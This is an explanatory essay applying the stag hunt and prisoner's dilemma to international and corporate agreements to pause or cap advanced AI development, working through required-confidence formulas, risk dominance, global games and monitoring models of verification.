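# Why verified agreements to restrain AI can still fail as coordination problems

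## AI restraint agreements, verification and the stag hunt

A restraint agreement is a deal between states or companies to pause, slow or cap the development of advanced AI. Each party can either restrain, by keeping to the limit, or race, by developing at full speed. People who design such agreements worry mostly about cheating, and their main remedy is verification, which lets the parties check whether the others are keeping to the agreement. Game theorists have long used the stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, to study another way cooperation can fail. In a stag hunt, everyone does best when all cooperate, and nobody gains by cheating. But a player who cooperates alone does badly, so players who doubt one another can all choose the safer option and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

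Some heads of AI companies have described their situation in a way that resembles a stag hunt. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, spoke together at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. According to the Forum's transcript, Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the arrival of very capable AI right, "but that would require some coordination". Amodei, who expected such systems sooner, said he wished Hassabis's longer timeline were right. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said,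 the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out.

Neither man said in that session that he would stop if everyone else did. Hassabis came closer on another Davos panel. When asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, he answered "I think so", according to *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* in Transformer, a newsletter on AI. Amodei has since set a similar condition, opposing a pause by the American industry alone and favouring a global one that included China. He did so in a post on 6 December 2026, which Reuters covered in a story carried by The Express Tribune as *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The post followed an autumn in which he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all come out for slower development. He put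 the chances of China joining at "very low", "but we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the freeze would have to be verifiable.

### What an agreement would limit, and how the parties could check

Progress in AI depends on computing power, data and algorithms. Most detailed proposals target computing power, because it comes from expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can find and count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft agreement, for a coalition led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft measures the computation used to train a model in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>,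 and require neither for smaller ones. The limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as much computation.

The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cap on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can get a more capable model out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence (AI much better than people at every cognitive task) or that would make the agreement harder to verify.

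Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and find that most would check compliance in much the same way. States declare the chips they already have when they join. Monitors track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because very few firms can make them. Inspectors then visit the data centres to count the chips and set up cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could adopt this low-tech approach immediately if they granted each other access. Inspectors can also rerun some of the declared computing jobs to see whether the owner described them honestly. To find undeclared chips, governments would have to rely on satellites, electricity data, informants and spies. Small hidden sites are the hardest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites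 reliably pick out facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, so a site with only 16 could go unnoticed. Research leaves even fewer physical traces, though *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms that governments could try.

### Rousseau's hunters and the two prisoners

Rousseau told the stag hunt story in the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), while imagining how early humans first learned to work together. A group of men sets out to take a deer, and each knows he must stay faithfully at his post. When a hare comes within reach of one of them, he chases it without scruple and hardly cares that his companions lose the deer. Rousseau argued that such people had almost no foresight, so they could cooperate only when it served their immediate interests.

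Game theorists now usually tell a modified version of the story, in which two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare without seeing what the other does. Catching the stag takes both of them. Either can catch a hare alone, but a hare is worth much less than half a stag, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunters have full foresight, but each will still take the hare if he doubts enough that the other will go for the stag.

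The same structure applies to two parties, A and B, that have signed a restraint agreement. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and for now only their order matters.

The stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The better-known prisoner's dilemma is named after two suspects, each of whom does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. With the same two choices, it looks like this.

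The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The two games differ only in the payoff to a party that races while the other restrains, which is 3 in the stag hunt and 5 in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by restraining. Trust would not help them, because A would race even if it were certain that B would restrain.

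In the stag hunt, A's best choice depends on B's. If B restrains, A does better by restraining too (4 against 3), and if B races, A does better by racing (2 against 0). A set of choices is an equilibrium when no player gains by changing only its own choice. Leaving aside players who choose at random, the stag hunt has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, while the prisoner's dilemma has only joint racing. In the stag hunt, joint restraint is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Joint restraint gives the same payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, but it is not an equilibrium there because each party would gain by racing instead.

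The 0 is the payoff for a party that stops alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, so the country would give up its lead and gain the world very little time. The 4 is the payoff when everyone keeps to a pause. Amodei thinks a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety, according to The Express Tribune. The payoff for racing ahead while rivals stop, either 3 or 5, determines which game it is, and it depends on what a party expects from winning. It is 3 for a party that believes a hurried superintelligence would probably escape everyone's control, including its own, because a lead is then worth less than stopping together. It is 5 for a party that expects to control what it builds and gain lasting power from it.

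Transformer described the executives at Davos as caught in a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none will do it alone. That is also true of a stag hunt. In both games, the parties prefer joint restraint to joint racing, and the worst outcome for any party is to restrain alone. Hassabis's "I think so" does not settle which game he is in, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma could also sincerely advocate a pause that bound everybody. To find out, one would have to ask him whether he would stop if he knew for certain that every competitor had stopped and that he would face no penalty for continuing. Which game describes AI restraint remains in dispute, and different governments and companies may well be playing different ones.

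### Cheating and doubt

Verification has a clear purpose in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side can gain by breaking an agreement. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should be able to check compliance rather than rely on goodwill, because some actors may see a strategic benefit in violating an agreement. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, likewise assume an adversary that is trying to hide a data centre or a training run. They want verification that would very probably catch a violator, and do so before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. They also expect states to be much more willing to sign rules that they can verify.

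Suppose that inspectors are sure to catch a violation, and that the other parties then impose sanctions that reduce the violator's payoff by 2. Racing against a party that restrains now yields 3 instead of 5, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as the tables show. This is a real gain, because neither party has a reason to cheat if the other restrains, so joint restraint is now an equilibrium. But the payoffs in the bottom right-hand cell, where both parties race, are unchanged. Neither is in much of a position to punish the other, so each still gets 2, and neither can do better by restraining alone. Joint racing therefore remains an equilibrium too.

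How could two parties end up there if neither wants to cheat? Imagine two governments that both have the payoffs of the stag hunt, and that both know it. Government A would gladly restrain if it were confident that B would. But A also knows that B is in the same position, and that B might race out of fear that A is about to. A has no need to suspect B of greed or bad faith. It is enough for A to suspect that B is nervous, or that B thinks A is nervous. Racing gives A at least 2 whatever happens, while restraining could leave it with 0. Doubt about what other players will do, even when everyone knows the payoffs, goes by the name of strategic uncertainty, and if there is enough of it, racing is the sensible choice for both. (With these particular numbers racing is also risk-dominant, which roughly means that it is the safer bet under doubt.)

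Robert Jervis, a political scientist, applied this reasoning to rival states in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978). He ranked the outcomes for a state in the same order as for a hunter. A state most prefers that every state disarms, then that it alone is armed, then an arms race, and least of all that it alone is disarmed. States with these preferences do not want to attack anyone. They may still arm, because each must consider the others' fears as well as their aims, and the weapons that one state buys for its own defence make its neighbours less safe. Jervis thought states were more likely to cooperate when they would lose less if they cooperated and their partner defected.

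An arms race that began in fear looks much like one that began in ambition. An AI company that says it would like more time but carries on at full speed may be afraid of its competitors or may want to beat them, and an observer cannot tell which from its conduct alone.

Verification can still help in a stag hunt. Scher and Thiergart define it as a way of giving one party "greater confidence" that another is following the rules, and the hunters lack that confidence. But inspectors can only provide it about the past. They can certify that B's data centres did no forbidden training last week, but not what B will do next month if it hears a rumour about A. A long run of clean inspections might reassure both governments enough to maintain restraint, or a single ambiguous one might lead them to abandon it. It probably also matters whether A learns of a change in B's behaviour while there is still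 time to respond, or only once B is far ahead.

The payoff tables can't settle any of this because they don't show how confident real players become when they can watch one another. Suppose the parties to an AI restraint agreement can check each other's compliance, and each would keep to the limit if it were sure the others would too. When will they keep to it, and when will they race anyway?

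## Why the safer choice can win over the better one

Payoffs determine how confident a party must be that its partner will restrain itself before doing the same makes sense, but not how confident the party actually is. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) illustrates this with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Turning the bet down costs nothing. If you both accept, you both gain and neither has a reason to back out. Still, accepting only makes sense if you are at least 90% sure the stranger will accept, because at 90% the expected gain and the expected loss are both $9,000. Van Damme and Carlsson thought many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the other person first.

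### Required confidence

Suppose two parties to a restraint agreement have the same payoffs. Each gets *a* if both restrain and *d* if both race. A party that restrains alone gets *b*, and one that races alone gets *c*. The game is a stag hunt when *a* > *c* and *d* > *b*, and joint restraint is the better equilibrium when *a* > *d*.

Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will restrain. A's expected payoff is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* from restraining and *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d* from racing. Restraining is worthwhile when the first is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

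*p*(*a* − *c*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*).

On the left is what A gains by restraining if B restrains too, weighted by the chance of that. On the right is what A loses by restraining if B races, weighted in the same way. The lowest *p* that satisfies the condition is A's required confidence:

*p*\* = (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

In the stag hunt table of the previous section, *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2. A gains 1 by matching B's restraint and loses 2 by restraining while B races, so *p*\* is 2/3. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will restrain. A can expect 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 from restraining, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 from racing. A should therefore race, even though it thinks B will probably restrain and both prefer joint restraint. If B reasons about A in the same way, both race and get 2 each, and each can take the other's racing as evidence that its own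 caution was justified.

In a symmetric game like this one, racing is risk-dominant when *p*\* is above 1/2, because it is then the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to race or show restraint. Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, calls the same ratio the size of the safe option's basin of attraction. With *p*\* at 2/3, racing is the best reply to two-thirds of the beliefs A could hold about B.

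The formula leaves out the difference between *a* and *d*, which is how much better joint restraint is than joint racing. Suppose B's restraint became worth an extra 100 to A, whatever A itself did. Then *a* would be 104 and *c* would be 103. Joint restraint would pay A 52 times as much as joint racing, and *p*\* would still be 2/3, because A collects the extra 100 whether or not it restrains. Someone who convinces two governments that a pause would be enormously good for the world has therefore not necessarily made either of them readier to go first. (Real players do seem to notice the size of the prize. Silva describes two games with the same required confidence in which quite different shares of people cooperated.)

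Reducing what a party loses by restraining alone does help. The next table changes *b* and keeps the other three payoffs the same.

| Payoff from restraining alone (*b*) | Loss from restraining if the other races (*d* − *b*) | Required confidence (*p*\*) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 80% |
| 0 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 33% |

A party that gives its partner a 60% chance of restraining should race in the first two rows and restrain in the last two, even though its opinion of the partner is the same in all of them. A country with a long lead, or one that could restart its programme within weeks, would be lower in the table than one that would fall hopelessly behind after a few months' pause.

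A party whose main fear is losing control of the technology, whoever builds it, also needs little confidence that its partner will restrain itself. For that party, restraining alone is hardly worse than joint racing, since the rival builds the technology either way, and racing alone is much worse than stopping together. With *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, the required confidence is 1/7, or about 14%. Doubt about the partner matters far more to governments that fear each other more than they fear AI.

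### Parties with different payoffs

Two real governments would hardly have identical payoffs. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who later shared a Nobel prize with John Nash, dealt with that case in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the book that introduced risk dominance. Their criterion compares what the parties would lose by deviating from each equilibrium. A party that deviates from joint restraint loses *a* − *c*, and a party that deviates from joint racing loses *d* − *b*. Multiply the two parties' losses at each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. So joint racing is risk-dominant when

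(*d*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>A</sub>)(*d*<sub>B</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>) > (*a*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>)(*a*<sub>B</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>).

A little algebra shows that this happens exactly when the two required confidences add up to more than 1.

Suppose A has the payoffs used so far, while B worries less about falling behind and expects little from winning. B's *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 4, 1, 1 and 2, so it needs to be only one-quarter sure that A will show restraint. The product of the losses is 2 × 1 = 2 at joint racing and 1 × 3 = 3 at joint restraint, so joint restraint is now risk-dominant. But A still needs to be two-thirds sure that B will show restraint, and B's payoffs can reassure A only if A knows them.

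Harsanyi and Selten derived this criterion from a story about how players form expectations, which van Damme and Carlsson set out for the stag hunt. An outside observer knows that the parties will settle on one of the two equilibria but does not know how confident each party is in the other, so the observer treats every level of confidence between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A party that requires 2/3 will restrain only if its confidence is above that, so the observer expects it to restrain with probability 1/3. If both parties start from this forecast, each has less than the 2/3 confidence it needs, and both race. When the parties have identical payoffs, and so require the same confidence *p*\*, the forecast is 1 − *p*\*, which is high enough for restraint only when *p*\* is 1/2 or less.

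A party that thinks this way treats its partner's choice much like a chance event. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, criticise a cruder version, in which a player assumes that its partner is equally likely to do either thing. Their argument concerns a simpler coordination game, but it also applies here. If assuming even odds leads A to race, and B can work this out, B will certainly race, so A was wrong to assume even odds. Correcting the mistake gives A more reason to race, but because the original assumption was wrong, it can't explain why rational players would end up racing.

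Harsanyi and Selten would have told both parties in such a game to restrain themselves rather than race, because their theory ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance. They said the same about a harsher stag hunt devised by Robert Aumann, in which each player gets 9 if both cooperate, 7 if both defect, 8 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Cooperating is the better choice there only for a player who is more than 7/8 confident that the other will cooperate. They knew that their case for putting payoff dominance first was weak, and Aumann weakened it further in 1990 by arguing that even an explicit promise to cooperate would give a player no information in this game. According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi accepted the argument and dropped the principle. Harsanyi (1995) proposed a replacement in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*. It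 measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates from this how probable each equilibrium is, and takes the most probable one as the solution.

Gold and Colman think rational players can still choose the better outcome if they reason as a team. Each player asks what the two of them should do, sees that joint restraint is best for both, and does its part. This works if the players have common knowledge that both reason this way, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. But Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show that a rational player must think of itself as part of a team, and they look to morality for the reason instead. Rival governments that have insisted on inspecting each other's data centres are unlikely to assume that the other side is reasoning as part of a team.

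### Rare mistakes over many rounds

Game theorists have also derived the risk-dominant outcome without assuming anything about players' initial expectations. In "Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games", Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) studied a population that plays the same game repeatedly. Its members move towards whichever choice has been doing better, but occasionally make mistakes. H. Peyton Young's "The Evolution of Conventions", published the same year, has a similar result for players who respond to a sample of recent play.

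Suppose 30 players are all restraining, and each plays the stag hunt in the table against all the others in every round. If a few race by mistake, they do worse than the rest and go back to restraining. If 10 race by mistake in the same round, racing becomes more profitable and everybody switches to it. To get from universal racing back to universal restraint, 21 players have to restrain by mistake in the same round. If each player makes a mistake 1% of the time, 21 simultaneous mistakes are less likely than 10 by a factor of more than 10<sup>22</sup>, so over a long enough period the population spends nearly all its time racing. That share approaches 100% as mistakes become rarer. For two-player games with two choices and symmetric payoffs, this reasoning always favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, because it takes more mistakes to dislodge.

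"Long enough" is a serious qualification. A population that began by restraining would have to wait about four trillion rounds, on average, before 10 of its 30 members slipped at once, which is about 11 billion years at one round a day. The argument therefore has almost no bearing on an agreement that has to last twenty years, during which the starting point matters much more. The wait is far shorter if each player deals only with its neighbours. If the 30 players are in a ring, a restrainer with one racing neighbour has only half its neighbours restraining, less than the 2/3 it needs, so it starts racing too. Two adjacent racers are then enough to convert the whole ring.

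The result also depends on players slipping equally often whichever choice is the norm. They might be more careful while everyone is restraining, since they have more to lose. In the example, if players slipped once in a hundred choices while racing was the norm, restraint would outlast racing if they slipped less than about once in 17,000 choices while restraint was the norm. How players learn also matters. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that a population that copies its highest earners can settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead.

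For AI agreements, I would expect the biggest obstacle to be foresight.

The players in these models never look ahead, but a government that knows its partner will respond to its next move can consider that response before choosing.

### Small private errors about the payoffs

The same outcome can also arise in a single round if players observe the payoffs with small private errors, as van Damme and Carlsson (1993) supposed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. For example, let the value of racing be an unknown number *x*.

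| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, *x* + 1 |
| A races | *x* + 1, 0 | *x*, *x* |

The game is a stag hunt when *x* is between 0 and 3, including the familiar case where *x* is 2, and the required confidence is *x*/3. When *x* is below 0, restraining is better whatever the other party does. When *x* is above 3, racing is better whatever the other party does, and between 3 and 4 the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

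Neither government knows *x*. At first, both consider every value from −1 to 4 equally likely. Each then makes its own estimate, which is wrong by at most 0.01, and the two errors are independent.

A government whose estimate is above 3 will race. Suppose A's estimate is slightly below 3, so that A will restrain only if it is almost certain that B will too. A cannot tell whether B's estimate is higher or lower than its own, so there is a roughly even chance that B's is above 3 and B will race. A's confidence in B therefore can't be much more than 1/2, and A races as well. Each government can work out that the other will race at estimates slightly below 3, and the same reasoning then applies to slightly lower estimates. The boundary keeps moving down as long as *x*/3, the confidence needed to restrain, is more than 1/2, so it stops at 1.5. The same process runs upwards from 0, where a government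 with a slightly positive estimate needs very little confidence to restrain and has about even odds that its partner will. That boundary rises until it also reaches 1.5. Each government therefore races if its estimate is above 1.5 and restrains if it is below, which is the risk-dominant choice at every value of *x*.

So if *x* is 2, both governments race. Both know that they are in a stag hunt and that joint restraint would give each of them twice as much as racing, but this is not common knowledge. A knows that *x* is close to 2, but B's estimate might be a little higher than A's, and B might think that A's is a little higher still. Each step adds at most 0.02, so it takes at least 50 steps to get from 2 to an estimate at which a government would race regardless of what the other does. More accurate estimates make the chain longer without breaking it. Van Damme and Carlsson also tell the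 story with Rousseau's hunters, each of whom looks around and guesses how many hares are in the forest. A hunter who has seen few hares still worries that a companion has seen more, or that the companion is worried that he has.

No government reasons through 50 steps, but it may not have to. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, point out that a player makes the same choice if it treats every possible share of cooperators among the others as equally likely. With one partner, that means even odds. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, found that this rule came close to the best response to what their subjects did. Morris and Shin's argument also partly answers Gold and Colman. The even odds are no longer an arbitrary assumption about B, because a government whose estimate is right at the boundary can't tell which side of it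 B is on.

The region above 3 matters for AI because nobody has settled whether restraint is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The argument implies that two governments can be in a stag hunt, and both know it, yet still race because the game might have been a prisoner's dilemma. If they had common knowledge that *x* was between 0 and 3, the reasoning would have no starting point, and joint restraint and joint racing would both remain equilibria.

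With more than two parties, the ways of defining the safer equilibrium no longer agree. Suppose three players each get 1 if all of them cooperate, a cooperator gets nothing otherwise, and a player who opts out gets a fixed amount. Van Damme and Carlsson's method selects cooperation only if that amount is below 1/3, whereas Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance selects it up to about 0.38. When everyone has to cooperate, a party also needs more confidence in each partner as the number of partners grows. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that in a wide class of larger games, vanishingly small private errors still leave only one outcome, but which one can depend on fine details of the errors.

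Information that everybody shares can bring back both equilibria. Morris and Shin add a public estimate to a similar game, in which cooperating pays *θ* if the other player cooperates and *θ* − 1 if not, and staying out pays 0. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of *θ* around the public estimate, and *σ* that of the players' private errors. Only one equilibrium survives if

*σ*²(*σ*² + *τ*²) / (*τ*⁴(*σ*² + 2*τ*²)) ≤ 2π.

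If *τ* is 0.1, for example, *σ* can be no more than about 0.034, so the private estimates have to be roughly three times as accurate as the public one. Otherwise, both equilibria remain possible for some public estimates, because players who rely on the same report know a good deal about what the other is thinking. If two governments trusted a joint scientific assessment more than their own analysts, it might therefore make joint restraint possible where private doubts would have ruled it out. It could also make joint racing possible where restraint would have been the only outcome.

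The argument also needs the governments to be uncertain about the same thing. In another version of the hunt, van Damme and Carlsson let each hunter run into a hare by chance, independently of the others. A hunter who sees no hare then learns nothing about what his companion has seen, so the chain of worries does not start. Cooperation can survive if these temptations are rare enough. With the payoffs in the original stag hunt table, two governments could keep restraining AI as long as each thought the chance of the other being drawn away was no more than one in three. The original argument fits governments that make slightly different guesses about how much power next year's AI systems will bring. Governments that each wonder whether an election will bring an opponent of the agreement to power on the other side are closer to the hunters who run into hares independently.

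## What detecting violations does to the choice between restraint and racing

Even a slight doubt about whether restraint is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma can lead two governments to race. The type of game also determines what verification has to achieve. In a stag hunt, inspectors only have to reassure the governments, but in a prisoner's dilemma they must first give the governments a reason to comply.

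### Which game the parties are in

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the choice between restraint and racing is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about their own survival. In their view, racing is reckless if both are true. China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project succeeded. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be a disaster for the country that built it. And if a few people did control it, they could overthrow their own government. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should build it only if it expects somebody else to.

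Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough. They reason that a state needs less confidence in its rival as the gap between joint restraint and joint racing widens. As the required-confidence formula shows, that isn't true in general, but it is true if a state that races alone also runs most of the risks, which is what they believe. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraining alone, so a state would need to be only one-ninth, or 11%, sure of its rival. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.)

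In another of their examples, the United States is about to complete a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead, which it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. Given the 10% risk of losing control, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Inspectors would have to be very good to give it that much confidence.

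Critics of a pause usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, though their arguments often fit a stag hunt equally well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is only a reason not to stop alone. By contrast, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would give both countries the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

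Competitors can also race without expecting to gain from what they are building. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. In a large enough market, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a careful and an accelerated programme. In the model, one of them is certain to reach AGI first, so being careful is milder than a pause. Let *G* be how much more the winner gets than the loser, and *H* the harm that both suffer if either accelerates. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning. A country that is careful while its rival accelerates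 wins with a lower probability *x*. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff from the race by (1/2 − *x*)*G* but also causes it harm *H*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the harm, and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

Their payoffs also give a simple expression for the required confidence, although they do not derive it themselves:

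*p*\* = (1/2 − *x*)*G* / *H*.

Suppose accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, and the winner gets 8 more than the loser, so the expected gain is 2. If the harm from accelerating is 1.5, both countries accelerate whatever they believe about each other. If the harm is 3, each needs to be 67% sure that the other will be careful before being careful itself. If it is 10, each needs to be only 20% sure. Care becomes risk-dominant once the harm is at least twice the gain, because being 50% sure is then enough. Two officials who agree that acceleration does more harm than good could still disagree about whether it is safe to show restraint first.

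Roussel and colleagues add the possibility that catastrophe is so bad that a state should stop even if its rival does not. They assume that a winner who has raced faces a 15% risk of losing control. If two evenly matched states both think they know roughly what it takes to build superintelligence, and losing safely is worth nothing to them, the outcome depends on how bad they consider catastrophe. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if they consider catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and a stag hunt between about 1.6 and 8.9 times. Above that, each state stops whatever the other does. If the loser instead keeps 30% of what the winner gets, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A state with a long lead may also stop while its rival races, since the leader will probably win anyway and the laggard thinks it can win only by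 cutting corners on safety.

Doubts about the value of winning also weaken the case for a prisoner's dilemma, but verification helps only if those doubts are strong enough. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from payoffs of 3 for joint restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for joint racing and 0 for restraining alone. They argue that racing would make war more likely and leave less time for safety research, so they lower the payoff from joint racing to 1, which still leaves a prisoner's dilemma. They then question whether a country could ever get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals, who might steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, the same as for joint restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a state with these payoffs loses nothing by racing if its rival restrains,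 and gains 1 by racing if its rival races, so it should restrain only if it is completely certain that its rival will too. Verification can make restraint the better choice only if the payoff from racing alone falls below 3.

### How monitoring can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman say that verification does not change the payoffs of the game, but also that neither state has a reason to defect because the other would see it and defect too. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the other state responds in time, a state that starts racing gains less than it would have by racing in secret.

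*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) builds that response into the payoffs. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted a test for agreements such as Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to pause for several years. The model begins with a prisoner's dilemma. Before it pays for any monitoring, a country's payoffs are:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting) |
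| Country races | 3.2 (unanswered breakout) | 1.0 (contested race) |

Gan calculates all four payoffs from the same assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the technology is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both race, they share control equally. If only one races, it takes full control. The risk of catastrophe is 10% when neither races, 20% when one does and 40% when both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Racing while the other pauses is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, so without monitoring each country would race even if it were sure the other would pause.

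With monitoring, the country in the lead first proposes a monitoring intensity *m*, the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if one side were secretly racing. If the other country, the follower, refuses, both race and get 1.0. If it accepts, each gives up 27*m* of its payoff in advance, and then both simultaneously choose whether to restrain or race. When only one of them races, the inspectors may detect it within the response window, the time in which the other country can still respond before the violation becomes decisive. If they do, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up with 1.0, as in an open race. If they don't, the violator gets 3.2 and the country that restrained gets 0.6.

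The threat to restart is credible in this example because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by continuing to wait. With a response window of *w* months, the chance that inspectors detect the breakout in time is

*q* = 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>.

A country that races alone can then expect 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q*, or 3.2 − 2.2*q*. To deter it, monitoring has to bring this down to 2.5, so *q* must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Gan expresses the same condition as a minimum monitoring intensity of 0.383/*w*.

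Inspectors who would miss two out of three violations can still deter them, because a violator who escapes detection gains only 0.7 over joint restraint, while one who is caught loses 1.5. With a window of 12 months, inspectors need to make only 0.032 findings per month, or about one every 31 months on average. Gan points out that a government might not tolerate a 68% chance that a breakout succeeds, even if it expects nobody to attempt one, and would then have to pay for more monitoring than deterrence requires.

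Monitoring also has an upper limit, because joint restraint is worth only 1.5 more than racing. Neither country will devote more than 1.5 to monitoring, which produces at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings per month. This participation condition and the deterrence condition can both hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but inspectors may also learn military secrets, which would reduce how much monitoring a government will accept. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this risk the main obstacle to arms control. Katzke and Futerman think the problem is smaller for superintelligence, because inspectors could distinguish such a project from most civilian AI work and nothing else in the economy would depend on it until it succeeded.

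### The response window shrinks during a pause

In the main example, the follower is six months behind when the pause begins. If it raced in secret, it would take 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, because 81% of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's methods. As the gap closes, the follower has less and less to absorb and has to do the rest with its own research.

Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore moves faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries is the same. If the follower breaks out after a year of compliance, it catches up in 8.61 months, and after two years it needs only 5.74. The response window falls below the critical 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. Monitoring could still deter a violation after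 that, but it would cost more than joint restraint is worth to either side.

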